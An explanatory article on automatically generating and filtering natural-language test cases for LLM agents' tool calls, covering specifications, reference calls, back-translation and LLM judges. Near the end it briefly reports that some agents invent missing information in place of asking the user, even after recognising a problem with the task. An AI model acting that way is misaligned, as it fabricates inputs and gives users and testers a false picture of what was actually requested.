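# Generating natural-language test cases for LLM tool use and filtering them by naturalness and accuracy

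## What a natural-language tool test consists of

A natural-language tool test checks whether an AI agent turns an ordinary request into the right software instruction. The tester sends the agent a message, records which function it calls and with which values, and compares that call with the correct one, which the tester chose beforehand. Companies that connect language models to their databases, booking systems and help desks need many such tests. Several research groups now produce them automatically. One language model writes the messages, another scores them, and only messages with high enough scores enter the test.

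### Tool calling

By itself, a language model only produces text. It can describe how to open a support ticket but can't open one. Tool calling, also known as function calling, connects the text to working software. A tool is a function or web service that the model can call by giving its name and arguments (the values it needs to run).

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange between an application and a model into five steps. The application sends the model the user's message and a description of each available tool. If the message calls for a tool, the model replies with a tool call, which names the tool and gives a value for each argument, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The application runs the matching code with those values. It then sends the output back to the model, which either answers the user or makes further calls. For a question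 about the weather in Paris, the model would call get_weather with "Paris" as the location. The application would fetch the temperature and return it to the model, which would put it into a sentence.

The model outputs its choice of tool and the argument values as text, and ordinary software runs the tool. In business systems, the tool often wraps a web service and places each argument in the address, query or body of a web request. Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) describe this arrangement in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*. A ticket can therefore fail to appear because the model picked the wrong tool or passed a wrong value, or because the service was down or refused the password. A test can distinguish these causes if it examines the call as well as the final answer. The model, its tools and the surrounding software make up the agent, and the agent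 under test is the one whose reliability the tester wants to measure.

### What a specification holds

A model learns about an unfamiliar tool from its tool specification, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose, parameters (the named slots that arguments fill), types and constraints. The application includes this description in the model's input, so the wording matters. OpenAI recommends asking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only this description.

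Take a help desk's tool for opening tickets, create_ticket. It has a subject and an email address, both text, a priority from 1 to 4, and an optional due date. Its specification could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_ticket",
  "description": "Open a ticket with the IT help desk.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "subject":  { "type": "string",
                    "description": "Short summary of the problem" },
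      "email":    { "type": "string",
                    "description": "Email address of the person affected" },
      "priority": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 4,
                    "description": "1 low, 2 medium, 3 high, 4 urgent" },
      "due_by":   { "type": "string", "format": "date",
                    "description": "Date by which to solve the problem" }
    },
    "required": ["subject", "email", "priority"]
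  }
}
```

The part under "inputSchema" follows JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for specifying what a piece of JSON may contain. JSON has no date type, so due_by is a string with a date format. The list of required parameters omits due_by, so a call without it is valid.

Two formats for such descriptions are common. Web services usually use OpenAPI, whose current version is the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0*. An OpenAPI document lists a service's operations. Each operation can have a unique identifier, a description, a list of parameters, a request body and the possible responses, and each parameter has a name, a location in the web request and usually a schema. Programmers wrote many of these documents for other programmers, so a tester has to convert them first. Bandlamudi and colleagues turn each operation into one tool. The identifier becomes the tool's name, the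 descriptions become the text that the model reads, and the parameters become the input schema. A name produced this way, such as "getApiV2Tickets", may give the model little indication of what the tool is for.

The other format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), was made for agents. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 and about a year later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). A program that offers tools through the protocol is an MCP server. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns the specifications of its tools when it receives a "tools/list" message and runs one of them when it receives a "tools/call" message. Each specification follows the form of the create_ticket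 example and may add a schema for the tool's output. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change log, the July 2026 revision also lets MCP schemas use every keyword of the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, including if/then/else conditions. The owner of create_ticket could use one to require a due date for every ticket of priority 4. Many servers have not yet adopted the revision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, probed a random sample of 1,000 registered server addresses in November, and 73% of those whose version they could observe showed only the older protocol. For now, many conditions between parameters are presumably written in prose descriptions, if at all.

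Even a thorough specification determines only the form of a call. Developers can force a model's output to fit the schema, and OpenAI advises always turning on this "strict mode". In strict mode, a model will not send a list where the schema requires a number. It can still send priority 2 for a problem that the user called high priority, or put a colleague's address in the email field, and both calls would be valid. A tester needs to know what the user asked for to catch such errors.

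### The parts of a test case

A test case pairs a request with an expected outcome. The request is the natural-language message that the agent receives; some papers call it an utterance or a query. In the simplest kind of test the expected outcome is a reference call, the tool call that counts as correct, with all its argument values. Some papers call this the payload. For the help desk it could be:

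```json
{
  "name": "create_ticket",
  "arguments": {
    "subject": "VPN down",
    "email": "ana@example.org",
    "priority": 3,
    "due_by": "2026-12-11"
  }
}
```

A request to go with it might read: "Please open a high-priority ticket called 'VPN down' for ana@example.org. It needs to be fixed by December 11, 2026." The message contains all four values, but the agent has to convert two of them. It has to rewrite the date and turn "high-priority" into 3, which it can do only because the specification explains the scale.

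Running the test also requires the tools or substitutes that behave like them. *MCPAgentBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents that use MCP tools, counts a test case as complete when it has a task description, a tool definition with checked mock code, and a unique solution. The mock code returns a plausible result in place of the real service, so a test doesn't, for example, file fake tickets with a real help desk. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), a system from Apple that builds tests from MCP specifications, stores a prompt, an ordered list of expected calls with typed arguments, and an invented response for each call. It adds a multi-turn conversation when a scenario has enough substance. The expected calls are hidden from the agent and serve as the answer key.

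The word "unique" in the *MCPAgentBench* definition matters because a comparison with one reference call is fair only if the request allows no other correct call. If the message above had only said that the VPN was not working, "VPN not working" would be as good a subject line as "VPN down", and a strict comparison would fail an agent whose call was correct.

### Why testers generate their cases

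One reason to generate test cases automatically is the number of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers about 177,000 public MCP tools, and Wang and colleagues counted 49,562 records in the official registry of MCP servers on October 24, 2026. No single tester faces all of these, but even a modest collection needs many cases because each tool has several combinations of parameters worth trying. Bandlamudi and colleagues generated 747 cases for 88 tools. Writing each case by hand means inventing a situation, choosing plausible values, phrasing the request and working out the correct call. For specialised business software, the writer must also know the business.

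Test cases could also come from records of real use, but a new tool has none. Karumuri and colleagues call this the cold-start evaluation problem and consider it most severe for new, private or fast-changing tools. A company that wants to test whether its agent can handle create_ticket before any employee uses it cannot look up how employees phrase their requests. Even once logs exist, they record what the agent did, and someone must still decide what it should have done.

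Published benchmarks avoid that labour, but they test other people's tools and probably don't include create_ticket. They also contain less variety than their size suggests. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) compares the tools of randomly drawn MCP servers with those in two benchmark collections. In the raw files of one collection, version 4 of the widely used Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, 68.8% of entries repeated another entry's tool name and description exactly, compared with 0.4% of the tools from the MCP servers. A benchmark may have good reason to ask several questions about one tool, but a high score then covers fewer distinct tools.

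Fixed tests also go out of date when tools change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. In a separate sample of remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fine fell from 72.7% to 52.0% within twelve weeks. These servers came from public platforms, and a company's internal tools may well change more slowly, but a change affects a test in the same way. Suppose the help desk replaces its priority numbers with the words "low" to "urgent". An agent that follows the new specification sends "high", but the old reference call still has 3, so the test wrongly records a failure. With automatic generation, the tester can produce a new set of tests from the new specification. An MCP server can send a notification when its list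 of tools changes, which the tester can use as a signal to do this.

### From specification to pass rate

To create a test case, a program reads the tool specification and generates a valid call, which becomes the reference call. A language model then writes a request that should lead to that call. A second model, the LLM judge, uses a written rubric to score the request for accuracy (how completely and correctly it conveys the reference call) and naturalness (how much it reads like something a person would write). A filter discards every case that scores below a threshold. The agent under test receives the remaining requests, and a program compares its calls with the reference calls. The agent's pass rate is the share of test cases it completes correctly. The framework of Bandlamudi and colleagues at IBM is the clearest published example, and IBM has packaged the generation steps as software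 in AgentToolkit's *Test Case Generation Component*.

LLM judges are also used after a test run, to grade what the agent did. Liu and colleagues used them both before and after the run. First, a model rated each task out of ten for solvability and practical utility, and the researchers dropped tasks that scored below 9 for solvability or below 6 for utility. Agents then attempted the remaining tasks, and an LLM judge and human reviewers assessed the records of those attempts. Filtering by naturalness and accuracy happens before the run. A procedure like IBM's doesn't need a judge to grade the agent afterward, because it compares the agent's call with a reference call. But a judge's mistakes still affect the result, because the judge helped decide which questions the agent faced.

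The accuracy of a test case is different from the accuracy of the agent being tested. Suppose the reference call contains due_by, but the generated request leaves out the deadline: "The VPN is down, please open a high-priority ticket for ana@example.org." The request is incomplete and should get a low accuracy score. If the filter lets it through anyway, an agent that opens the ticket without a due date fails the test even though it followed its instructions. With the complete request, an agent that sends priority 2 also fails, but because of its own mistake. A faulty case can also let an agent's mistake pass, as when the request says "urgent", the reference call has priority 3, and the agent wrongly sends 3.

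Published scores can cause the same confusion. Karumuri and colleagues report a mean "tool-calling" score of 0.911 out of 1 for their system. This is a judge's rating of the scenarios the system generated, not an agent's success rate, and a new agent could fail most of those tests.

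## Generating the tool calls to be tested

IBM's procedure begins by having a language model generate the reference call in two steps. The model first collects the rules for each parameter from the tool specification, then picks values that satisfy them. If the resulting call is invalid or makes no sense, the test will be bad however carefully the request is worded.

### From constraints to calls

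The first step comes from Kim, Stennett and colleagues (2023), who presented a program called RESTGPT in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve REST API Testing*. A model reads the name and description of each parameter and extracts four kinds of constraint:

- Type and format constraints. In create_ticket, due_by is a string that holds a date.
- Value constraints. The priority lies between 1 and 4.
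- Examples, meaning values that a parameter can take, such as the names of countries or currencies. The specification of create_ticket has none, so the model has to invent an email address.
- Operation constraints, which link parameters to each other. The help desk might require a due date for every ticket of priority 4.

Ordinary testing software can't use rules that are written only in prose. In one banking service, the description of the parameter sort_order mentions the values ASC and DESC, but the machine-readable part only declares a string. An older tool, which looked up parameter names in an online knowledge base, proposed "List of colonial heads of Portuguese Timor" as a sort order, while RESTGPT found ASC and DESC in the description.

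Kim and colleagues tried RESTGPT on nine services whose documentation contained 333 known rules. It extracted 306 of them, along with 9 false ones. The parameter values it produced were less reliable. On average, they were valid for 73% of a service's parameters, and for a genetics service, only 38%. RESTGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass, so these figures are out of date. Values may well remain harder to get right than rules, though, because a rule is usually in the documentation, while a valid location code may exist only in the service's database.

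For the second step, Bandlamudi and colleagues put the specification, the constraints and the format of any nested parameters into one prompt and ask a model for a call. The prompt also names one of three scenarios: only the mandatory parameters, all parameters, or a subset that the model chooses. For create_ticket, the three calls could be:

| Scenario | subject | email | priority | due_by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
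| Mandatory parameters only | Printer jams on floor 2 | raj@example.org | 2 | (none) |
| All parameters | VPN down | ana@example.org | 3 | 2026-12-11 |
| Subset that the model chooses | Laptop stolen | li@example.org | 4 | 2026-12-07 |

The third call uses the same parameters as the second because create_ticket has only one optional parameter, which leaves two valid combinations. A tool with ten optional parameters has up to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. IBM's tools had as many as 41 input parameters, and its 747 cases come to about eight per tool. For the larger tools, the tests covered a tiny share of the combinations, and a model chose which ones. A more systematic method is to use a covering array, a small set of tests in which, for example, every pair of parameter settings occurs at least once. Bandlamudi and colleagues mention an older program, RestCT, that uses covering arrays, although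 it depends on fixed text patterns to recognise links between parameters.

### Call first or request first

A tester can generate either the tool call first, as IBM does, or the user's request first. If the call comes first, the correct answer is known before the request is written. A program can check the call against the schema, run it, and go through the tools one by one so that each is tested.

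However, a valid call may not do anything a user would want. One of IBM's generated requests asks the agent to update a person's record with the time format "14:14:14", the location ID "Paris" and the reporting manager ID "JOBPOSTING-6-1227". The researchers quote it as an example of stilted wording, but the task would be strange even if the wording were natural. If an agent fails on it, the company learns little about how the agent will handle its employees' requests.

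Starting with the request makes a sensible task more likely. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to produce 1.5 million examples for training agents. Five language models read the specifications of 495 MCP servers, wrote tasks and named the tools each task should need. A model then scored the tasks for qualities such as realism and ease of checking, and the researchers dropped the weak ones. Three models attempted the remaining tasks with the real tools, and the researchers kept the attempts that passed further automatic checks.

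With this method, nobody knows the correct call until a model finds it. Toucan's tasks come with tool names but no argument values. That may be good enough for training data, but in a test, the answer key would contain the solving model's mistakes. The test would also lean towards easy tasks, because the tasks that model failed would be dropped. A tester who wants to compare an agent's call with a reference call is probably better off starting with the call, as long as there is a way to keep the tasks sensible.

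### Running the calls before writing the question

In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) start with the calls and also run them before any question is written. A model first sorts the tools by function, such as finding an entity, retrieving data about it or analysing the data. It also collects permissible values, partly by sampling the data. A model then outlines a task, and a search program fills each slot in the outline with a tool whose inputs the earlier tools can supply. For example, the sequence might be match_company, retrieve_financial_statement and calculate_growth. The pipeline then picks a company and a year and runs the three calls. If they succeed, a model checks the record of the run, called a trace, and writes three questions for it, ranging from explicit to vague.

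This should produce fewer pointless tasks, since the calls form a recognisable piece of work and the company exists. An LLM judge rated the realism of the questions at 9.85 out of 10, compared with 9.35 for Toucan's. This is weak evidence because no people rated the questions.

The pipeline produced 2,587 valid traces and 616 invalid ones, a valid-trace rate of 80.8%. Ouajdi and colleagues report a rate of 15% for Toucan. An accepted trace cost $0.05 on average and took 30 seconds, compared with $0.12 and 114 seconds for Toucan.

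The meaning of these rates depends on how "valid" is defined. In the new pipeline, a trace is valid if every call ran and returned usable output, and if the same language model that drafted the outline then judged the whole trace consistent. The software could also pick new values or loosen its matching rules along the way, which presumably let some traces pass that would otherwise have failed. The 80.8% doesn't measure whether the questions fit the calls, because the questions were written later. A question that left out the year, for example, would not have lowered the rate. Each valid trace received three questions, 7,761 in all, and the paper describes no later filter for them.

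Toucan's filters also check the quality of the tasks, so they could reject a case whose calls worked. Ouajdi and colleagues don't explain how they counted the 15%, and the main text of Xu and colleagues' paper doesn't include that figure. The two pipelines also differ less in cost than in these rates. If the averages include rejected attempts, each attempt cost about four cents in the new pipeline and less than two in Toucan. The comparison makes it plausible that early execution saves money by removing broken calls before a model writes anything about them, but it doesn't establish that five times as many of the finished tests are good.

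Running the calls first also requires tools that a tester can run safely. The four sets of tools in this study mostly look things up and analyse data. To run create_ticket safely, the tester would need a separate copy of the help desk's system.

### Tasks that need several calls

Many requests need more than one call, and later calls often depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, to assign a new ticket to a technician, an agent must use the ticket number that create_ticket returned. A generator must therefore produce calls that work together as well as being valid individually.

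Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, handle this with a state machine, a model of what exists at each moment and how each call changes it. For the help desk, the machine would start with no tickets, and a ticket could be assigned only after a call to create_ticket had added it. Their program, StateGen, lists the calls that are possible in the current state, picks one, updates the state and repeats. To vary the sequences, it favours pairs of linked calls it has rarely used. It can also add a branch to a sequence, which does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't.

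Two GPT-4.1 agents then translate the finished program into instructions. One writes them, and the other approves them, asks for changes or declares the task impossible, for at most three rounds. The researchers run the program in a test environment and record the result as the expected outcome. The model under test has to write a whole program, whereas an agent makes one call at a time, but the method of building sequences would suit both.

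For comparison, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write programs directly from the documentation. Many of these needed repairs before they would run, for example because variables were wrongly defined, and they contained fewer different pairs of consecutive calls than the state machine's programs. The state machine avoids most of these problems, but someone has to model each API by hand, and the three collections in the study had only five or six API functions each. Valid programs also didn't always make good tests. Three of the researchers read all 180 pairs of program and instructions and rejected 27 for faults such as ambiguous or unnatural wording.

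Apple's Agent Seer generates test scenarios from an MCP specification alone, without a hand-built model or working tools. A language model first explains what each tool does and why an agent would call it. It then writes the requests with their expected calls, followed by invented outputs and conversations. Karumuri and colleagues generated 337 scenarios from seven specifications this way and turned 54 of them into conversations.

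Because the model writes the request and the calls together, the calls tend to have a purpose, but nothing outside the model confirms that they are right. In scenarios for the Redis database, the model often left out a stored item's expiry time when the situation implied one. An agent that set the expiry time would then differ from the reference call and could fail even though its call was better. The invented outputs can also contradict one another because the model generates each separately. For example, one call might open ticket 5012 and the next might return only ticket 7741. Karumuri and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of values for each scenario to fix this.

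### Finding bad and missing cases

All of these methods can produce values that fit the declared type but make no sense. One of IBM's test requests asks for a help-desk ticket with status 302 and priority 16. A schema check for create_ticket would reject the priority because the specification sets a maximum of 4, but it would accept 16 if the specification declared only an integer. In that case, the tester has to run the call on a test copy of the service or, as Ouajdi and colleagues do, draw values from existing records.

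The tester also has to discard the calls that the service rejects. Bandlamudi and colleagues run every generated call, but they use the service's response as the expected result and don't describe discarding rejected calls. A person should also read a sample of the calls, because a bad call can still run successfully. The same ticket has the subject "Teams" and the description "ADMINs Team", which any service would presumably accept as text, although no one could tell from them what the problem is.

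Dependencies between parameters are harder to check from the specification. Ohsome, a service that calculates the area of map features, lets the user define a region with boxes, circles or polygons. The descriptions of these three parameters state only that one boundary parameter must be present. A caller who sends two gets an error message saying that only one is allowed. IBM's "all parameters" scenario would always break this rule.

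*LlamaRestTest* (Kim, Sinha and Orso, 2025) uses such error messages. When a service repeatedly rejects calls, the program gives the parameter descriptions and the error message to a small language model trained to infer the missing rule. On a set of 17 known dependencies, this model identified 12 and RESTGPT identified 9, so a tester who relies on extraction alone should expect to miss some rules. Running each call and treating a rejection as a sign of an unknown rule will find more, but only where the software enforces its rules. If the requirement that urgent tickets have a due date is only office policy, create_ticket will accept a call without one, and someone has to add the rule by hand.

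When a model chooses what to test, it can also leave out whole tools. Agent Seer's prompt includes the number of tools and an instruction to cover all of them in the scenarios, and a second prompt lists any that are still missing. For six of the seven specifications, which had 14 to 56 tools, every tool appeared in at least one scenario. For the seventh, the drawing program Illustrator, only 36 of 64 tools (56%) did. The number of tools may not be the only reason, because Illustrator also had the fewest scenarios, 27, while Redis had 96 for its 47 tools.

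The model can also generate calls to tools that aren't in the specification. Three of Agent Seer's scenarios for the version-control program Git contained calls to fetch, revert and filter-repo. These are real Git commands, which the model presumably knew from its training, but no agent limited to the specified tools could pass those tests. These calls made up 3 of the 893 in the whole collection.

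A short program can find untested and invented tools by comparing the tool names in the calls with those in the specification. Comparing parameters and permitted values in the same way is also useful, because ten tests of create_ticket could all omit the due date or never use priority 4.

A procedure that starts from a call also produces no cases in which the agent should call nothing or ask the user a question. Bandlamudi and colleagues describe neither kind. Such a test does not penalize an agent that answers every message with a tool call. Xu and colleagues made no-call cases by shuffling the tool specifications between tasks, so that an agent received a request without the tools it needed. They kept only the attempts in which the agent made no call, which makes sense for training examples because these should show correct behaviour. A test built the same way would leave out the requests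 that led a model to make a wrong call, which are probably the most useful ones.

For the help desk, a tester could take a good create_ticket request, remove that tool from the agent's list and expect no call. Someone should first confirm that none of the remaining tools can do the job. To test whether the agent asks for missing information, the tester could delete a mandatory value. The request "Please open a high-priority ticket called 'VPN down'" has no email address, so the agent should ask for one, unless it can look up who is writing. Both cases need their own expected outcomes. The usual accuracy filter would wrongly discard the second request for lacking an address that the tester left out on purpose.

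## Writing a user request for each tool call

IBM's procedure gives a language model the reference call and the tool specification and asks what request a person might have written. This is a form of back-translation, a term from machine translation, where researchers run a translation program in reverse to produce matching pairs of sentences. The agent under test later does the opposite, producing a call from the request.

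A good request sounds like something a person would write and still lets the agent work out every argument. For the reference call about the VPN, a model might write any of these requests:

- Request A: "Create a ticket with subject VPN down, email ana@example.org, priority 3 and due_by 2026-12-11."
- Request B: "Hi, could you log a ticket for ana@example.org? Call it 'VPN down' and make it high priority, please. She needs it fixed by December 11, 2026."
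- Request C: "Can you log a ticket called 'VPN down' for ana@example.org? It's fairly urgent, she'd like it fixed by Friday."

Request A lists the parameters, so an agent can pass the test by copying them. Request B reads like a message to a colleague, but an agent can still work out all four values. Request C sounds just as natural but doesn't give enough information to determine the priority or the date. Most tests need requests like B. A model given no guidance on style tends to write requests like A, and one strongly encouraged to sound natural can easily write requests like C.

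### Why the requests sound robotic

In its very short sample prompt, IBM asks the model what the natural-language utterance should be for a given function and its input parameters, then supplies the specification and the reference call. The prompt doesn't describe the user, show examples of good wording or explain which values the model should put into everyday language.

Bandlamudi and colleagues found that the generated requests often sounded robotic and just listed the parameters. The earlier request with "Paris" as a location ID sets twelve fields in one sentence. The last name is seventh and the first name twelfth, although anyone writing the message by hand would have put them together.

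The researchers also quote a request that they consider fluent. It also goes through the fields one by one, but in several short sentences and with ordinary phrases such as "my job title". Its values are no more coherent, though, because the user's main email address belongs to a Jane Doe and the work address to an Alex McCaw.

The level of detail in the prompt may explain much of the copying. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's side of a conversation and tried several ways of describing what the user wants. When the description contained every detail, the model just repeated it, so they used a general summary of the user's goal and left the details to the model. Back-translation can't leave out the details, because the request has to lead to one particular call. The model needs to see all the values and is likely to copy the parameter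 names along with them.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

IBM tried to solve the problem by fine-tuning a model on examples of better requests. It compared requests from Mixtral-8x7B, which it only prompted, with requests from the much smaller Granite-3B, which it fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA takes little compute because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

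The training data combined 400 simple functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with at most ten parameters, and 120 human-curated calls with more parameters, closer to those of business software. In the leaderboard, a model reads a question and produces a call. The researchers reversed this and trained Granite to produce the question from the specification and the call. They used 364 of the 520 examples (70%) for training, 78 (15%) for validation and 78 (15%) for testing.

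The fine-tuned Granite wrote more natural but less accurate requests than the prompted Mixtral. It is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to fine-tuning, because the models also differed in size and origin. A model as small as Granite might omit values from a long call even without fine-tuning. IBM also doesn't report results for Mixtral with examples of natural wording in its prompt, which would have been the easiest thing to try. And since most of Granite's training examples came from a benchmark, it learned to imitate benchmark questions, which may not be worded the way a company's employees write.

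Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, but later work on simulated users points to a similar trade-off. Naous and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM-8b, on the users' messages from about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They compared it with GPT-4o, which they prompted to play a user, keep messages short and make occasional typos. On average, an AI-text detector rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

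The prompted models conveyed more of the task, though. In simulated conversations about mathematics and programming problems, GPT-4o covered 84.7% of the required information, and UserLM-8b covered about 76%. UserLM-8b also often added demands that were not in the task, such as asking the assistant to name a function "rabbit". In a back-translated test, an invented demand could make the reference call wrong.

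Much stronger models still have this problem. In an example from *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol conveys its task accurately, but its messages are unusually polished and exhaustive. The paper also presents UserLM-2.0, which is trained on real users' messages and then with reinforcement learning. LLM judges reward it for conveying the task, while another model learns to distinguish its conversations from real ones. By the paper's definition, it produced valid conversations for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, a large improvement in combining accuracy with naturalness.

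All of these simulators hold whole conversations, in which a user can mention a forgotten detail later. A single-message test doesn't allow this, so a request with a missing value makes the test unusable. A strong prompted model is therefore probably the better choice for back-translation today, since a stiff request still makes a usable test if it is complete.

Ideally, the model that writes the requests should not also be the agent under test. In *EnterpriseSynth* (Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 45 requests for operations of GitHub, Stripe and Slack, then had to choose the right operation for each request from 15 candidates. It was always right for GitHub and Stripe, and right at least 93.3% of the time for Slack. The researchers warn that this only measures whether a model can recover the operation it wrote the request for. A back-translated test could overstate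 an agent's accuracy in the same way, because the agent would be reading requests in its own phrasing.

### Completing the request first and rewriting it afterwards

A tester can also produce a complete request first and then make it sound natural. *Lost with a Map* (2026) does this for simulated users who search a database. A program fills in templates that state each of the user's requirements in a fixed form, and a language model rewrites the result. The system fell back on the template for only 84 of 51,112 user messages.

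The rewriting seems to have preserved most of the information. The language model being tested produced exactly the right database query 3.2 percentage points less often with the rewritten messages than with the templates. Part of that drop may have occurred because natural wording is harder to interpret, not because information was lost. A rewriting model has many more chances to lose information when the request is for a tool with 41 parameters.

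For create_ticket, the template would produce request A, and the model would rewrite it as request B. The prompt could require the model to keep the exact subject and email address, but allow it to reword the priority and date as long as each has only one possible meaning. A simple program could then check that request B contains both the subject and the address, and use request A if it doesn't.

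*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang et al., 2025) rewrites its requests more freely. Its 104 tasks require tools from 28 MCP servers. The model o4-mini first writes a detailed task with concrete values, then turns it into a "fuzzy" request. The prompt for the second step bans tool names, lists, step-by-step instructions and stock openings such as "I need to analyze". It calls for contractions, a personal reason for the request and some uncertainty.

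In fields that need precise inputs, such as unit conversion and scientific computing, the rewritten request must keep every number. In other fields, the prompt encourages phrases like "around 150 or so" and reserves exact values for when they are necessary. It also requires relative dates, such as "next 7 days". Even in the prompt's engineering example, a flow rate of 0.5 kg/s becomes "about 0.5 kg/s".

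This looseness works in MCP-Bench because an LLM judge grades the agent. The judge also reads the detailed task, and its instructions say that an agent may interpret the vague version differently and still be right. A program that compares a call with a reference call can't allow for different interpretations. A tester who uses the rewriting prompt for such a comparison should therefore remove the rule about relative dates and require the model to keep every argument value.

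The prompt also makes the requests repetitive, because it tells the model to end each one by asking for evidence in a conversational way. One published request ends with a user who can't bring vague information to a team, and another with a user whose friends expect concrete facts. Either ending is believable alone, but a hundred users would not all finish this way. A judge that scores one request at a time is unlikely to detect the repetition, so someone should also read a batch of requests together.

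### Personas and planned conversations

Giving the model different people to imitate can make its requests more varied. Xu and colleagues used two prompts to create new versions of Toucan's tasks. The first moves a question to a different setting and kind of user. The second keeps the setting but adds complications, such as a tight deadline, a compliance rule or a disagreement between colleagues. Both prompts require the new question to use the same tools, but neither fixes the argument values.

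That is no problem for Toucan, which has no reference calls, but it can make the answer key wrong in a test that has them. If the user becomes a school secretary with a broken projector, the ticket needs a new subject and a new email address. The tester should either choose the persona before generating the call or let it affect only the tone. For example, a manager in a hurry might write, "Ticket pls: 'VPN down', ana@example.org, high priority, fix by Dec 11 2026." Natural requests need not be polite or even grammatical, and this one has the same four values as request B.

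It is not clear how much personas help. Xu and colleagues tested the variations only as training data. Adding them to the rest of the data hardly changed the trained model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard (64.74% without them, 64.56% with them). They didn't measure whether the variations made the requests more natural.

*ToolFlow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) plans a whole conversation before writing any of it. A program first picks tools whose parameters or outputs have similar descriptions, since these tools are likely to belong together, such as those for booking flights and checking the weather. GPT-4 then outlines in general terms what the user will ask for at each turn, with some small talk in between. In one sample outline, the user reserves a meeting room, changes the reservation, chats about having too many meetings and then books several more. Three GPT-4 agents, playing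 the user, the assistant and the tools, turn the outline into a conversation.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers produced 8,000 conversations with each combination of the two methods. GPT-4 then rated 200 conversations from each set on a scale from 1 to 5. It also rated 200 from MultiWOZ, an established collection of conversations created by people.

| Choice of tools | Planned conversation | Naturalness | Accuracy |
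|---|---|---|---|
| Related tools | Yes | 3.72 | 4.92 |
| Related tools | No | 3.00 | 4.84 |
| Random tools | Yes | 3.51 | 4.87 |
| Random tools | No | 2.93 | 4.90 |
| MultiWOZ | (created by people) | 3.98 | 4.95 |

Planning raised naturalness by about 0.6 to 0.7 points, much more than choosing related tools did. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but this doesn't show that ToolFlow avoids IBM's trade-off, because the two papers' scores measure different things. ToolFlow's naturalness rubric puts more weight on how the conversation flows and whether real users behave that way than on word choice. Its accuracy score rates the information in the conversation, whereas IBM's rates how well a request matches a reference call. ToolFlow also filtered out faulty conversations before GPT-4 rated the rest.

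GPT-4 both wrote the conversations and rated them. As a check, four doctoral students rated 50 examples, and their scores correlated less closely with GPT-4's for naturalness (0.61) than for accuracy (0.86). The results are good evidence that planning helps when a test has several turns. They are less useful for wording a single request, because most of the gain seems to come from the order of the requests and the small talk between them.

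### When the request leaves the call undetermined

Request C describes the problem as "fairly urgent" and asks for a fix "by Friday". The specification of create_ticket defines priority 3 as high and 4 as urgent, so an agent could reasonably choose either. The correct date depends on when the agent reads the message, and an agent that doesn't know today's date can only guess. On Monday, December 7, 2026, "by Friday" means December 11, which matches the reference call. If the tester runs the test a week later, an agent that correctly sends December 18 will fail.

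This kind of fault is easy to miss during back-translation. Anyone who reads request C next to the reference call will probably take Friday to be December 11 and "fairly urgent" to be 3, because the call contains those values. IBM's LLM judge also has the reference call when it scores a request. The agent under test gets only the request, the tools and whatever context the tester provides.

The simplest way to resolve the date is to give it to the agent. ToolFlow's prompts include an example where system messages give the current time and the user's location. A user in Shenzhen asks for a flight to Beijing "on June 1st", and the assistant fills in the year and the departure city from those messages. For request C, the tester can store the date with the test case and tell the agent on every run that today is Monday, December 7, 2026. Any mock tools should use the same date, because a mock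 help desk that used the real date might reject a due date that had already passed.

Supplying the date doesn't settle the priority. For that, the tester can accept more than one answer:

```json
{
  "today": "2026-12-07",
  "name": "create_ticket",
  "accepted_arguments": {
    "subject": ["VPN down"],
    "email": ["ana@example.org"],
    "priority": [3, 4],
    "due_by": ["2026-12-11"]
  }
}
```

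An agent now passes with either priority but still fails if it sends 2 or picks the wrong day. The tester should decide which values to accept before seeing any agent's answers, because it is tempting to excuse a wrong answer after seeing it. A long list of accepted values suggests that the request needs rewriting. If all four priorities would pass, the test no longer checks the priority.

The third remedy is to expect a clarifying question. In *MultiVerse* (2026), human annotators wrote some requests with information missing, such as the new time of a family dinner. A language model plays the user and gives the missing details when the agent asks for them directly. It declines other questions, so that the agent can't get information from the user that it should look up with its tools. The 199 validation tasks of this kind contain 268 missing details, typically one per task.

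Such tests can catch a serious fault in which an agent invents missing information instead of asking the user for it. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, describes agents that do this even after recognising a problem with the task. An agent like this might pass an ordinary test by guessing correctly. Other agents do ask, but so vaguely that the user can't give a useful answer.

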